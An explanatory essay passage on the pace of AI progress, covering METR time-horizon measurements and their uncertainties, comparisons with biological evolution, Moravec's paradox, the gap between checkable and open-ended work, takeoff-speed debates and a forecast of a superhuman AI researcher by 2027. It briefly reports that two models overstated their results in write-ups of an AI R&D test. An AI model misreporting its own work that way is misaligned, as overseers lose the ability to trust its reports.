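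A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system can work alone for two hours, or do everything a person can do in that time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. The people who set the times were also new to each project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new hires or freelancers, who would be slower than someone who already knew the code.

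By METR's measurements, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra, released three and a half years later, reached about a working week. If that week is 40 hours, the horizon grew nearly 700-fold, doubling 9.4 times, or once every 4.5 months on average. Even specialists had expected a shorter horizon. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year and gave about a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026).

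The individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. In January 2026 METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. The 95% interval for one leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR added longer tasks in its November update. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, each horizon shifts by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with task length would affect the growth rate. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which ErnestScribbler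 couldn't check.

A steady doubling time can also hide uneven progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

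The larger problem is how far the trend applies outside the test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with what OpenAI and Google found on their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is growing. This is a good reason not to treat "a working week" as a week of anyone's actual job. It is weaker evidence against METR's own measurements, because the comparison uses horizons that other people estimated from scores on other tests.

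### Why engineers improve AI faster than evolution improved brains

Mutations are copying errors in DNA, and they arise without regard to what an animal needs. Most do nothing or cause harm. Even a helpful one usually disappears, because its first few carriers may die young or have few children for unrelated reasons. In a standard model from population genetics, a mutation that gives a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of surviving this early stage. If it does survive, the time it takes to spread to everyone is roughly

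(2 / s) × ln(2N) generations

where s is the advantage and N is the size of the population. For an advantage of 1% in a population of 10,000, this is about 2,000 generations, or 50,000 years for hominins. An AI company that finds a better training method can use it in its next model.

Engineers also know more about which changes to try. A training program calculates which way to adjust each weight. Natural selection has no equivalent calculation and acts on whole animals, so an animal with a mutation that improves its memory may still leave no offspring because of a bad leg. Researchers have to guess more when they change the training method itself, but they can test an idea on a small model in hours.

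What an animal learns dies with it, except for what other animals copy. AI developers can start a new model from the weights of an old one, or train it on the old model's best answers. They can also combine ideas from unrelated systems, whereas a useful arrangement of neurons in a crow can't spread to apes.

The long time between generations explains only part of the gap between the pace of brain evolution and that of AI progress. With a generation of 25 years, hominin brain volume took about 76,000 generations to double, so the average brain grew by around a hundred-thousandth per generation. If it had grown by 1% per generation, it would have doubled in about 1,700 years. Rapid change is biologically possible, since the guppies that Kotrschal and colleagues bred for larger or smaller brains differed in brain size by about 9% after two generations. Hominin brains probably grew slowly because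 larger ones needed a lot of energy and improved survival only slightly, so selection for them was weak.

AI development also has costs and delays. Epoch AI reports that the cost of training runs grows about 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold. Together these multiply to about 5.2, enough to account for the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. Most of that growth therefore comes from higher spending, which can't keep rising at this rate for long. If it did, the cost of a training run would go from $1 billion to about $80 trillion in nine years, which is most of the world's annual output. Training compute depends on investment much as brain growth depended on food. The largest data centres also take about two years to build.

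### Cultural evolution and what AI inherited

Cultural evolution falls between natural selection and engineering. People can change a technique on purpose and pass it on within a lifetime, without waiting for genes to change. But each child has to learn everything from the beginning, and skills disappear when nobody masters them.

Robin Hanson roughly estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging and every 1,000 years under farming, and has doubled about every 15 years since industry began. The foraging figure is little more than a guess based on population, but even if it is far off, the economy now grows thousands of times faster than brains ever did. People's brains barely changed between farming and industry, so the acceleration came from larger populations, writing, trade and science.

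In one sense, AI continues this process. People used their evolved brains to design the chips and algorithms, and language models learn from what people have written. A fair account of how long AI took to reach its present abilities would therefore include the time it took to produce those people and their writing. The total is about 4.2 billion years of evolution plus roughly 70 years of AI research.

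The comparison is therefore evidence that engineers can improve an existing kind of system much faster than natural selection can, but not that they could have produced intelligence from nothing in a few decades. Progress may also slow once models have learned most of what people have written down, though it hasn't so far. Developers now train models partly on the models' own checked solutions, and some of the 2026 proofs went beyond anything in the human literature.

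### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec observed that computers could already play draughts or take intelligence tests at an adult level, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these skills so good that people don't notice how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and people do it slowly and badly, so it is easy for machines to match.

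The table of doubling times doesn't cover robots. METR's tasks are all done on a computer, so its trend isn't evidence about when a machine will be able to do physical work such as fixing a sink.

Robots have nevertheless improved quickly at some very old skills. In April 2025 the fastest humanoid robot in Beijing's half-marathon took 2 hours and 40 minutes. A year later the winner, from the phone maker Honor, took just over 50 minutes, faster than the human world record. Vertebrates have been running for nearly 300 million years, so by Moravec's explanation running should have been among the last skills for machines to match. Moravec also listed vision, and a model trained on a few months of a child's video can now judge depth and predict what happens when a hand pushes an object.

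Manual tasks have been harder for robots than running, which repeats one movement thousands of times. Kitchen work, for example, involves handling soft, slippery and unfamiliar objects. Developers can let a simulated robot practise walking for the equivalent of years, but cloth, food and cables are difficult to simulate, and recordings of people handling them rarely include the forces involved. There is also no collection of hand-movement data comparable in size to the text on the internet, so companies often pay people to steer robots through tasks one at a time.

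Moravec was right that the effort a task takes people is a poor guide to how difficult it is for machines. His explanation has held up less well, because the evolutionary age of a skill doesn't predict the order in which machines acquired it. The supply of examples and the ease of checking results seem to predict it better. They also explain why some recent and purely mental skills, such as choosing a good research question, remain difficult for AI.

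### Work that a program can check

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt. A program can check proofs or run software millions of times a day, but it can take years to find out whether a research plan was wise. When feedback is that slow, engineers lose much of their speed advantage over natural selection.

The measured acceleration fits this account. Epoch AI's capability index, which combines scores from many tests, rose by 6 points a year among models without step-by-step reasoning and by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, but those measures focused mainly on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

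METR's November update also included tasks that need judgement. Models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But they are improving at tasks that need judgement too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" for those of a year earlier. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on its own office work.

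Inventing a training method is an especially important case, because AI systems that could do it well would speed up their own development. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of this ability. The test used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Models that had never seen the method's paper had to find something as good, and could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

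This is good evidence that those models couldn't reliably do original research alone, but the standard was very high. They were compared with a human method that had worked well enough to publish, and many researchers must have spent similar sums on ideas that failed. Epoch AI would need to give human researchers the same problem and budget to find out how far behind the models were. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method, which shows how quickly such a test goes out of date.

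In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to transform society and keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on checkable work and on open-ended work. They also think that how quickly people and organisations change will set the pace of AI's effects. On this view, AI might automate much of AI research without leading to superintelligence. METR's results support the claim that a gap exists. Whether it is growing is harder to establish, because open-ended work has no agreed scale and newer models have improved at it as well.

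### What the step from ape to human implies for AI

Chimpanzees and people have similar brains, yet only people have been to the Moon. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 about whether this is evidence that AI's power will jump suddenly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that hominins became far more capable within a few million years, a short time for evolution, without a brain a thousand times larger or an entirely new design. He infers that the returns from improving a brain didn't shrink as brains got better. He expects AI to go further because an AI system could improve its own program and then use the improved version to find the next improvement, which hominins couldn't do with their brains.

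Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on this in 2008, credits culture instead. He thinks the important change was the ability to learn reliably from others, which let many people build up knowledge over a very long time. He expects AI to advance the same way, with improvements spreading among many companies, so that one system is unlikely to get far ahead of the others.

Paul Christiano, who later founded an AI safety research group, gives a different reply in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that natural selection favoured chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing, and hardly at all for building technology. The technological ability of human ancestors was therefore far below what a few changes could have achieved, and it rose quickly once selection began to favour it. AI companies have tried to make useful systems from the start, so they should already have found most of the easy improvements.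 Christiano expects very fast change, but without a sudden leap. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

The human record gives some support to both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Apes that grow up among people don't acquire full language, so culture was not enough without changes to the brain, as Yudkowsky would expect. But the long delay between the appearance of modern skulls and modern behaviour fits Hanson's account better, as does the arrival of farming and writing without any known change in the brain. The brain also grew gradually, and its growth looks sudden only on the scale of life's whole history.

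So far AI has developed more as Christiano expected. Scores on some individual tests have leapt, such as the rise on ARC-AGI-3 from 7.78% to 62.7% in two months, but broader measures show growth speeding up without a sudden jump. Christiano's argument is weaker for abilities that companies weren't aiming at or couldn't measure, which might still improve abruptly. A smooth trend up to 2026 also doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because his prediction is mainly about what happens after AI systems take over AI research.

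### A forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this point is close. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. The term means AI so good that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the best human team in the world without AI. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

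Their main evidence is a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. At that rate, a year's worth of progress takes about seven months. Three months earlier, the chance of an effect this large by November was less than 4% under even the group's most aggressive model.

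Lifland and colleagues then projected the trend in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line put the arrival of the superhuman researcher in the second half of 2027, and extending staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work put it in mid-2028. The runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027.

Several of the methods use the same estimate from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. METR would not have been surprised by any total speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the number. The forecast also assumes that AI will acquire the research judgement it lacked in METR's and Epoch AI's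 tests. That could happen within a year or two if the pace of improvement at designing tests is typical, but the evidence for that pace is a single step from "clearly below" to "borderline above", which is very little data for projecting a trend.
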